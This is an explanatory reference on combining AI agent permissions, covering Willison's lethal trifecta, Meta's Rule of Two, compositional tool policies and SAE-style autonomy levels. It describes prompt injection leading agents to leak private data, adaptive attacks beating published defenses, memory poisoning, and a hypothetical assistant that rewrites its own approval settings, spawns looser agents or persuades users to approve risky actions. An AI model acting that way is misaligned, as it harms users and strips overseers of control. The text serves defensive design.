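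Enck and his co-authors tried the rules on 311 popular apps from Google's official store. They reported five with dangerous functions and another five whose permissions were reasonable for the apps' purposes. Strict enforcement would have blocked the second five, which were useful apps making up 1.6% of the sample. The test doesn't measure what share of malicious apps the rules would catch, because the sample was popular apps rather than known malware. Kirin also checks apps one at a time, so it would miss a banned combination of permissions split between two apps that exchange data.

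Android and iOS now ask owners to judge sensitive permissions, such as location or the microphone, one at a time, usually when an app first needs them. Owners can refuse one and keep using the app, which they couldn't do on Android in 2009. But Android grants ordinary internet access without asking, so an owner who allows the microphone may not realize that the app has both microphone and internet access.

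### Willison's three conditions

A language model that reads an email may follow instructions in it as if they came from the user. The software developer Simon Willison named this problem *prompt injection*. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users against giving an agent three things together:

1. Access to private data.
2. Exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written.
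3. A way to communicate with the outside world.

An attacker could then use the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these weaknesses, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. People who connect tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

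One permission can meet more than one of the three conditions, so a reviewer who only counts tools would miss some sets that meet all three. Permission to read email meets the first two, because an inbox contains private messages and also accepts messages from strangers. Willison describes one set of GitHub tools that met all three, because it could read public reports, read private code and publish changes.

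Filtering out malicious instructions would be less restrictive than a rule that removes the outward route, but unlike that rule, it depends on recognizing attacks, and filters have a poor record. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes how researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported with almost no attacks succeeding. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

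The warning covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out might still delete a company's records because of something it read. In 2026 Willison was still applying the warning to new products, including ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning and widens the third condition. An agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

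- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file or a booking. If the agent needs all three properties, Meta allows this only with a person's approval or another reliable check, an exception that Willison's advice does not include.

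Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The developer could restrict any of the properties:

| Properties kept | Restriction on the email assistant |
| --- | --- |
| B and C | It reads messages only from trusted senders |
| A and C | It has no access to real private data, for instance because it runs in a test environment |
| A and B | It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft |

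The assistant can keep its email tool in every row, so the rule covers how an agent may use a permission as well as whether it has one. This makes the rule more precise than a ban on holding two roles together.

Like dynamic separation of duty, the Rule of Two applies to a session. That scope is better justified here, because a new session starts without the untrusted text in the model's working context. But if the assistant saved some of that text in a file, it can read it again in a later session. Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

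Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harm other than data theft. In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that acts on untrusted input can do damage even without access to anything private. One of the rule's authors accepted the objection and described the rule as a minimum that is not sufficient for security.

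Meta states that the rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can fail if users confirm warnings blindly. That weakness appears serious, because most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study accepted a dangerous command. Meta also expects that some useful agents will not fit the rule, such as those that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective, but it doesn't estimate how many.

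### Policies for chains of tools

In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft propose software that checks an agent's set of tools before the agent starts and then tracks the data the agent handles.

Each tool has a policy that specifies the most sensitive class of data the tool handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether that data may leave the organization, and whether the tool sends data out. The policy also lists the parts of the network where the tool may run, the longest session it allows, and security controls, each set to Allow, Restrict or Deny.

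Before a session, the software combines the policies by taking the strictest value of each item. If *C*ᵢ is tool *i*'s data class, *Z*ᵢ its permitted network zones and *τ*ᵢ its time limit, and *C*₀ is the class of the starting data, then:

*C* = max(*C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ)

*Z* = *Z*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Z*ₙ

*τ* = min(*τ*₁, …, *τ*ₙ)

If any tool's data must stay inside, that restriction covers the whole session. The software rejects a set of tools if no network zone is left, or if the set includes an outbound tool and its combined class is Confidential or higher. If a control on data leaving the organization is set to Deny, the software also rejects any set that includes an outbound tool and has a combined class above Public.

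Adding a tool can therefore only tighten the combined policy. The whole set still needs checking, because with three tools, each pair can share a zone even when no zone is common to all three. If their zones are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair passes but the three together fail.

The software has two modes. In *clearance mode*, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the set, so tools from different classes can't work together. *Taint mode* drops that requirement but keeps the limits on sending data out. Schneider and colleagues tried both on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies:

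| Combinations | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Groups of three policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Pairs of tools, in either order | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Groups of three tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These figures don't measure lost work, because many of the blocked combinations may be ones nobody would use, and Schneider and colleagues did not run agents on real tasks. They acknowledge that the rates depend on how the catalogue distributes tools among the classes. Even one tool's classification can matter. The email sender is the only tool that both handles Internal data and sends data out, and neither mode allows it to be combined with any tool under another policy. Read literally, the last check would reject the email sender even by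 itself.

Once a session starts, the second part of the system records the most sensitive data the agent has touched:

*session class* ← max(*session class*, *class of the new data*)

The class never goes down during the session. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries, which are Confidential and must not leave the organization. The query succeeds, but when the agent then tries to upload a file to the cloud, the software blocks it and ends the session. In a second scenario, the agent handles only public data and finishes its work. In a third, the agent opens a restricted legal memo first, and the software blocks its next outbound call.

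Tracking the data could be much less restrictive than banning tools, because the office assistant could send public price lists until it opened the salary file. But the catalogue's policies appear to rule out all three scenarios, because each combines tools for internal data with an outbound tool, and the first check rejects that combination in both modes. The scenarios therefore show only how tracking would work by itself. Tracking across sessions would also require accurate labels on anything the agent saves.

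Schneider and colleagues defend strictness by arguing that a company can correct a policy that blocks legitimate work but can't take back leaked data. That is a good reason to lean toward blocking, but it assumes that people keep the software on. Many Claude Code users bypassed its permission prompts, and users could also bypass a checker that often stops ordinary work.

Other tests of such checkers are also limited. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports correct decisions on all 20 of its run-time scenarios, eight of which involved combinations of actions. Three versions of the checker, one using formal logic, one using simpler hand-written checks and one using a language model, all got the same score. The researchers designed the small set of scenarios together with the rules, so the result shows that the software applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules cover real use.

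*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between rules that need only the agent's current action and rules that also need its history. In its recorded sessions, five of the rules needed only the current action, while rules about payees and outside recipients depended on earlier data. A company may therefore find that some of its concerns don't require a check on combinations.

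### Verdicts on the office assistant

The table applies each rule to the 11 combinations of the office assistant's four permissions. Some of the rules need assumptions:

- For separation of duty, the manager treats each permission as a role. She bans sending email together with reading files, and sending email together with reading email.
- The Kirin-style rule follows the structure of the call-recording rule. It bans reading email (which can trigger an action), reading files (the private data) and sending email (the way out) together.
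- Only staff have written the files, while anyone can write to the inbox. Both contain private data, and saving a file counts as changing state.
- Schneider and colleagues' catalogue has no tool for reading email, so the assistant's has the same policy as their file reader.

| Permissions | Separation of duty | Kirin-style rule | Willison | Rule of Two | Schneider and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
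| Read email, read files | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read email, write files | Allow | Allow | Allow | Supervise | Allow |
| Read email, send email | Forbid | Allow | Avoid | Supervise | Block |
| Read files, write files | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read files, send email | Forbid | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Write files, send email | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
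| Read email, read files, write files | Allow | Allow | Allow | Supervise | Allow |
| Read email, read files, send email | Forbid | Reject | Avoid | Supervise | Block |
| Read email, write files, send email | Forbid | Allow | Avoid | Supervise | Block |
| Read files, write files, send email | Forbid | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |
| All four | Forbid | Reject | Avoid | Supervise | Block |
| **Combinations not simply allowed** | **6** | **2** | **4** | **6** | **7** |

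The separation column shows the static form. Under the dynamic form, the manager could grant all four permissions as long as the assistant never had a banned pair active in the same session.

The rules disagree largely because they are meant to prevent different things. An assistant that can read and write files and send email might send a client the staff salaries by mistake. Willison's conditions and the Rule of Two allow these permissions together because no outsider can give the assistant instructions. Separation of duty forbids the combination because file contents could leave the office, whatever the reason.

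The last column also blocks a harmless pair, writing files and sending email, so the manager loses useful work for little gain in safety. She could reclassify the tools, but labeling the email sender Public to get it past the check would misdescribe a tool that handles internal messages.

Some verdicts depend on small details about the office. If the sales folder also contains documents from customers, reading files exposes the assistant to untrusted content, so reading files and sending email together would meet all three of Willison's conditions. An assistant that reads email and writes files can cause this change itself by saving a customer's message in the folder.

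### Rating permissions one at a time

A simpler method is to rate each permission separately and combine the ratings. Suppose the manager rates writing files 1, reading email 2, reading files 2 and sending email 3, with higher numbers meaning greater risk.

She could give each combination the rating of its riskiest member. Reading files and sending email would together get a 3, the same as sending email alone, so the rating doesn't reflect any danger added by combining them. Such dangers seem to be common in agent software. Schneider and colleagues cite tests by Wu and others on 20 open-source agent applications, where 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

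The ratings for reading files and sending email add up to 5. But so do the ratings for reading email, reading files and writing files, and an assistant with only those three permissions can't send anything out. The manager could fix this by rating sending email 10 and flagging every total of 12 or more, which reproduces the separation column exactly. But to choose those numbers, she had to already know which combinations she wanted to flag.

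Sometimes no choice of numbers works. Suppose a company wants to forbid two pairs of permissions:

- Change a supplier's bank details (*b*) and approve payments (*a*).
- Read payroll (*p*) and send email (*s*).

It is content to allow *b* with *s*, and *a* with *p*. Let each letter also stand for that permission's rating, and suppose the company flags any total of at least *T*. The forbidden pairs require:

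*b* + *a* ≥ *T* and *p* + *s* ≥ *T*, so *a* + *b* + *p* + *s* ≥ 2*T*

The allowed pairs require:

*b* + *s* < *T* and *a* + *p* < *T*, so *a* + *b* + *p* + *s* < 2*T*

Both can't be true. The company has to list the forbidden pairs, because a total doesn't record which permissions contributed to it.

### Risk and autonomy

All the rules in the table grade the risk of harm or leakage, which can differ from how much the assistant does without a person. For example, an assistant that can read and write files and send email leaves the manager less to do than one that can read email and files and write reports but can't send the reports. Yet the Rule of Two requires supervision only for the second, because outsiders can send it email.

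The Rule of Two affects autonomy through the supervision it requires. If the manager approves every email and file change, Meta allows the assistant to have all four permissions.

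## Whether the driving rule carries over to AI agents

An office manager who approves every email and file change is supervising her assistant, much as a Level 2 driver supervises a car. The resemblance suggests an argument that runs from cars to agents:

1. An automation level depends on which features are engaged together.
2. Permissions divide a task between a person and an agent, as speed control and steering divide the control of a car's motion.
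3. When an agent's permissions cover every step a person used to perform, she moves from doing the work to supervising it.
4. That move gives the agent more autonomy.

If all of this is right, permissions that look modest individually can together give an agent greater autonomy. Several authors have compared driving levels with agent autonomy, but this argument does not appear in any of the sources consulted. The argument and the defense that follows are this reference's own.

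### Authors who borrow the driving levels

Numbered levels of automation are older than J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. But recent work on agents mostly starts from the driving levels.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels modeled on J3016. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, which develops security guidance for companies. At Level 1, a person must approve each action, such as every email before the agent sends it. At Level 2, the person approves a plan and the agent carries out all its steps. At Level 3, the agent acts freely within set limits, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and asks about anything beyond them. At Level 4, people only watch for anomalies. At Level 5, the agent can set its own goals, which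 Reavis considers unsuitable for companies today.

These levels depend on what a person approves, not on how many tools the agent has. Reavis does not discuss what a second tool would change, but he asks, without answering, whether a system should have one level or could be at Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. The caterer's agent was mixed in this way at first, since it saved its list freely but asked before each email. A single level for the whole job would have to reflect the strictest step, because the agent must stop at the first action that needs approval. In a car, by contrast, ACC and lane centering work in parallel, so ACC can control speed even while the driver is still steering.

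Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, start from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the company behind the system, typically the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for driving offenses while the car is driving itself, not the person in the driver's seat. They propose five levels for agents and would shift liability in the same direction, from mostly users at Levels 1 to 3 toward developers at Levels 4 and 5.

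An agent's level in this scheme depends partly on its access to external tools, so a new tool could count toward a higher level even if the user's role stayed the same. Soder and her co-authors do not say how several tools combine. The British law generally relieves the driver of responsibility only from SAE Level 3 upward, so a driver who adds lane centering to ACC remains responsible for the driving. If adding permissions to an agent works the same way, the caterer remains responsible for the emails.

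### Authors who object to the comparison

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that scales modeled on J3016 conflate what a system can do with what an organization lets it do. An employee may be able to do a job and still need approval first. The team, from ExxonMobil, therefore rates each system separately for capability (C1 to C5) and allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). The capability rating sets the highest autonomy level the company may allow, but the company can choose a lower one.

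| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do | Capability needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Single tasks, when someone calls it | Carry out the work, using the agent | C1, perception or simple reasoning |
| A2 | Advise | Decide and act | C2, advanced reasoning |
| A3 | Work through several steps | Supervise | C3, planning and using tools |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and the limits | C4, planning many steps and coordinating tools |
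| A5 | Run operations under a policy | Set the policy | C5, monitoring itself and adapting |

One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervisor agent passes the work to specialized agents, one to find the gap, one to read the logs and diagnose the cause, and one to start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialist at C3 but the whole system at C4, because together the agents break a goal into steps and carry them out. They conclude that the rating should apply to the whole system rather than its parts. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells. It also has a supervisor and several specialists, but they rate it only C3 because the supervisor sends each question to a single specialist.

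This is the nearest thing to a combination rule in the sources consulted, but it concerns capability rather than permissions, and the ratings are the team's own judgments of two systems. Still, the contrast between those systems fits the office assistant well. The rating rose when one specialist's results fed into the next one's work, but not when a system merely had several specialists. The combination raised the level ExxonMobil could allow from A3 to A4, but the company kept the data system at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data.

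Combining agents may achieve nothing. Feng and colleagues point out that if every agent in a system were at Level 1 on their scale, all of them would be waiting for an operator to give them a task.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis, goes further and calls "levels of autonomy" a fallacy. It criticizes the EU AI Act and other frameworks for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, arguing that an agent that operates other software by itself differs in kind from a chatbot. This criticism applies less to J3016, which forbids fractional levels and gives people a different role at Level 3 than at Level 2. But it could undermine the argument about permissions. If the first tool that can act makes the decisive difference, most of an agent's autonomy comes from one permission, and combining several adds little. The office assistant example is evidence against this, since an assistant that can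 only send email still needs someone to tell it what to send.

### Permissions used at different times

J3016 bases a car's automation level on which features are engaged together. Once a driver switches off ACC, it no longer contributes to the driving. But an agent's earlier work can remain in its files or memory. For example, the office assistant saved the salary summary on Monday and could email it on Tuesday.

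*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) argues that some attacks on AI agents built into cars become possible only when a system keeps information from one step to the next, plans tasks, or works with tools or other agents by itself. One is memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the agent's stored information. The paper also treats an agent's level as independent of the car's SAE level. A car that a person is driving at Level 0 could therefore have a highly capable agent that answers messages and books hotels.

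The claim can still hold if "together" includes what earlier permissions left behind. An agent's autonomy on Tuesday then depends on both Tuesday's permissions and the results it has stored, and the closure procedure can start from both. This makes the agent harder to assess than the car, because a driver can see from the dashboard which features are on, while the manager also needs to know what her assistant did last week.

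In this comparison, a standing permission is closer to an engaged feature than to equipment the driver hasn't switched on, although the match is not obvious because an agent may never use the permission. According to SAE International, the driver decides when to engage and disengage a Level 1 or Level 2 feature, but an agent decides for itself when to call a tool. Once the manager has granted permission to send email, the agent can send one without any further action from her. Treating permissions as engaged features therefore shows the most the agent could do unattended, which may be more than it does on a given day.

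### Dividing office work

Motion control in a car has only two parts, so two features can cover all of it. J3016's list of subtasks for driving as a whole is open-ended, because SAE International introduces it with the words "without limitation".

Office work has no such fixed parts. The caterer might describe sending reminders as three steps, while her bookkeeper might list ten, including a check for customers who have disputed their bills. The same permissions could cover every step on her list but only some of the steps on his. Soder's team acknowledges a similar limit in its comparison, noting that automated vehicles work in a "somewhat bounded domain".

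The division still works if people agree on the task and its steps beforehand. Suppose twelve customers are late paying, and each reminder takes three steps: looking up the amount owed, copying it into a message (or telling the agent what it is), and sending the message. The table shows how many steps the caterer carries out or decides herself once the job has begun. The numbers are invented.

| Agent's permissions | Looking up | Copying | Sending or approving | Total |
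| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Read invoices | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Send email | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send email, with approval | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Both, with approval for each email | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Without approvals, each permission alone saves her 12 steps and the two together save 36, which is 12 more than the sum. The extra 12 are the copying steps, because the agent can copy the amounts from the invoices to the emails only if it has access to both. With approvals, permission to send email saves no steps on its own, since she approves each message instead of sending it, and the other permission still saves 12. Together they save 24, again 12 more than the sum.

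The union rule for cars has no equivalent of the copying, because handing over both steering and speed doesn't eliminate a third task for the driver.

The objection is right that the size of the surplus depends on the list. If the caterer counted only looking up and sending, each permission would save 12 steps, both would save 24, and there would be no surplus. So two people with different lists could disagree about whether the permissions together save more than the sum of what each saves alone. They would still agree that an agent with both permissions leaves the caterer less to do than an agent with one.

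An agent that writes and runs code is harder to fit into such a table. Its code might look up invoices, send messages through another program, or become a new tool that the agent uses next week. Counting the tools by name misses these possibilities, so a reviewer should count what the code can reach. If the code runs on a computer that holds the invoices and has an open network connection, the agent should count as having both permissions from the start. Code that runs in a sandbox without the invoices or a network connection adds neither permission. This method gives a correct but unhelpful answer for an agent whose code can reach nearly everything, because the agent is already at the maximum and further permissions can't raise it.

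### Approving is not the same as doing

In J3016's example of parking by key fob, the car cannot move without the driver's continuous consent. SAE International still puts the feature at Level 2, because the system does all the steering, accelerating and braking. By that standard, a manager who approves every email an AI agent sends has handed over the work of writing and sending them. She still takes part, but her approvals are part of supervising.

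This reply assumes that she pays attention to what she approves, as the driver with the key fob watches for anything that gets in the car's way. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs only a simple approval to do the same, and judge the risks to be similar. They also ask how designers can keep people from giving approval without checking, but offer no data. In Anthropic's test, most of the paid testers accepted a dangerous command, which suggests that this does happen.

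Sometimes another agent, not a person, gives the approval. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists agents approving other agents as an emerging practice in software development. Feng's team allows an agent's "user" to be another AI, so on their scale an agent that waits for such an approval could still have an involved user. Under the working definition of autonomy, the approval doesn't count, because no person is acting or deciding.

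A more serious difficulty is that a person who no longer approves an agent's actions may not end up supervising it either. A Level 2 driver can see the car drifting and correct it before it leaves the lane, but a person watching an agent cannot take back an email once the agent has sent it. Watching counts as supervision only if the person can step in before harm happens or undo it afterward.

ExxonMobil's scheme includes a condition of this kind at A3, where an agent's actions must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible and an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. By the same reasoning, the caterer can supervise her agent's list of late customers without approving each entry, because she can correct it later. But if she stops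 approving the agent's emails, she can only read what her customers have already received.

The third step of the argument therefore needs a correction. Permissions that cover all of a person's steps make her a supervisor if she can still stop or reverse the agent's actions, and otherwise remove her from the task.

### When less work for a person means more autonomy

Whether such a change counts as more autonomy depends on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* sorts autonomy scales by whether they measure the agent's tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. Adding a task can directly raise the level on a task-based scale such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, but on Feng's scale the level can rise only if the user's role changes.

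In the example from Feng's team, the user's role changes across all five levels while the agent's tools stay the same. This leaves open whether changing the tools can also change the role, and the team accepts that an agent's capabilities can influence its autonomy. They do in the invoice example. When the agent can only read invoices, the caterer copies the sums and sends the messages, so she and the agent share the work and she is roughly a collaborator. When the agent can also send email with her approval, she only approves. Her role has changed, although she still controls every email that goes out. A role-based scale can therefore reflect the effect of combining permissions, as long as the new permission lets the agent take over work that the person was doing.

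The objection does hold against the simpler claim that more tools always mean more autonomy. If the caterer gives her agent a currency converter that it never needs for her customers, her role stays the same.

The conclusion would not hold if autonomy were defined by goals. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), which proposes levels for programming modeled on SAE's, defines agency as the capacity to carry out plans toward a given goal, and autonomy as the capacity to set goals independently. The caterer's agent pursues her goal however many permissions it has, so by this definition combining permissions increases its agency but not its autonomy.

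SAE International gives a similar reason for avoiding the word "autonomous". In law, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands, so by this definition a Level 5 car isn't autonomous either. The driving rule is about automation, so anyone who prefers this definition can restate the conclusion in those terms: permissions held together can automate more of a task than each does alone.

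The working definition also differs from J3016 in how it treats a person's decisions. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle remains at Level 4 because the system still does all the driving. Under the working definition, an agent that asked its user a similar question would be less autonomous than one that decided for itself. The driving rule is therefore a better guide to who does the work than to who makes the decisions.

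### One-time approvals and standing permissions

J3016 counts only sustained features, so adaptive cruise control (ACC) affects the automation level but automatic emergency braking doesn't. Approvals and permissions seem to differ in a similar way, since only a permission changes the caterer's role for later reminders.

Emergency braking and approvals are both brief, but the machine does the braking while a person drives, and a person gives the approval while the agent works. Software that blocks a single dangerous command and then lets the agent carry on is a closer match for emergency braking.

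A single approval can also have lasting effects. Suppose the agent asks the caterer to approve one command, and the command installs a program that emails every late customer each Monday. She decides once, but the program keeps sending emails for months. Emergency braking, by contrast, leaves nothing running after the car has stopped. A person using an agent therefore needs to know what will continue after she answers, as well as whether she is giving an approval or a permission.

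J3016's treatment of conventional cruise control suggests a further distinction, between running continuously and responding to events. If the Monday program sends the same notice to a fixed list whether or not the customers have paid, it does only the first. The caterer then still has to check who has paid and stop the notices that shouldn't go out, much as a driver using cruise control has to brake for slower cars. If the program checks the payments first, it takes over that part of her work too.

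### Where the combination stops

Driver-support features in a car cannot exceed Level 2 when combined, because the driver still has to complete the object and event detection and response (OEDR). The office assistant's permissions have no comparable built-in limit.

Office work also involves something like object and event detection and response (OEDR). Somebody has to notice that a customer has disputed a bill, or that a sales report contains salaries, and no permission gives an agent the judgment to do this. Under J3016, the driver has to keep watch however many driver-support features she engages, but a list of permissions doesn't require the manager to watch the assistant. Once the list covers reading, writing and sending, the assistant can finish the job whether or not anyone is in a position to catch its mistakes.

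ExxonMobil's scheme includes a policy against giving an agent more autonomy than its capability rating supports. Without such a policy, an organization could give every permission to an agent that performs poorly.

The manager can create a ceiling herself by requiring approval for a step the job can't do without. If every email needs her approval, permission to read more files will not let the assistant send a report by itself. But this works only if the assistant cannot change the requirement. Suppose the approval settings are in a file, and the assistant's permission to write files includes that file. In the notation for reachability, two rules apply:

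1. {write files} → {change the approval settings}
2. {change the approval settings, send email with approval} → {send email without approval}

| Starting permissions | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write files; send email with approval | Change the approval settings | Send email without approval |
| The same, with the settings file out of reach | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first row, the manager grants only two modest permissions, but the assistant can use them to gain a power she deliberately withheld. If any series of permitted actions ends in control of the approval settings, the assistant can remove whichever approval was restricting it. It could also restore a permission after the manager withdrew it. Drivers don't have this problem, because Level 1 and Level 2 features disengage immediately when the driver asks.

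Keeping the settings out of the assistant's reach is necessary but not enough. An assistant that can run code might send the report through another program that never asks for approval, or start a second agent with looser settings. It might also get the user to change the settings by asking. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

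Reavis argues that limits on autonomy must be technically enforced. He considers a policy that an agent may modify only test systems to mean little if the agent has access to the live ones and nothing blocks it. An approval setting that the agent can rewrite has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues describe several controls meant to prevent an unauthorized move from A3 to A4 in their data system. Each request carries the user's identity through to the tool, the software limits how many times the agents can repeat a loop, and nobody can alter the record of what the agents did. The team doesn't report any attempt to get around these controls, so their strength is unknown.

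While an approval requirement is in force, it restricts an agent more tightly than the Level 2 ceiling restricts a car. If a driver stops watching the road, the car may keep going, still at Level 2, with nobody completing the OEDR. An email that needs approval stays unsent until someone approves it, though that person may approve it carelessly.

The Level 2 limit is harder to remove, because the carmaker has to design a system that can perform the whole driving task. SAE International bases the level on the system's design, so a Level 4 prototype counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. A person's role in an AI agent's work can depend on a setting, which the manager can change in a few seconds. The agent can change it too if its permissions allow.
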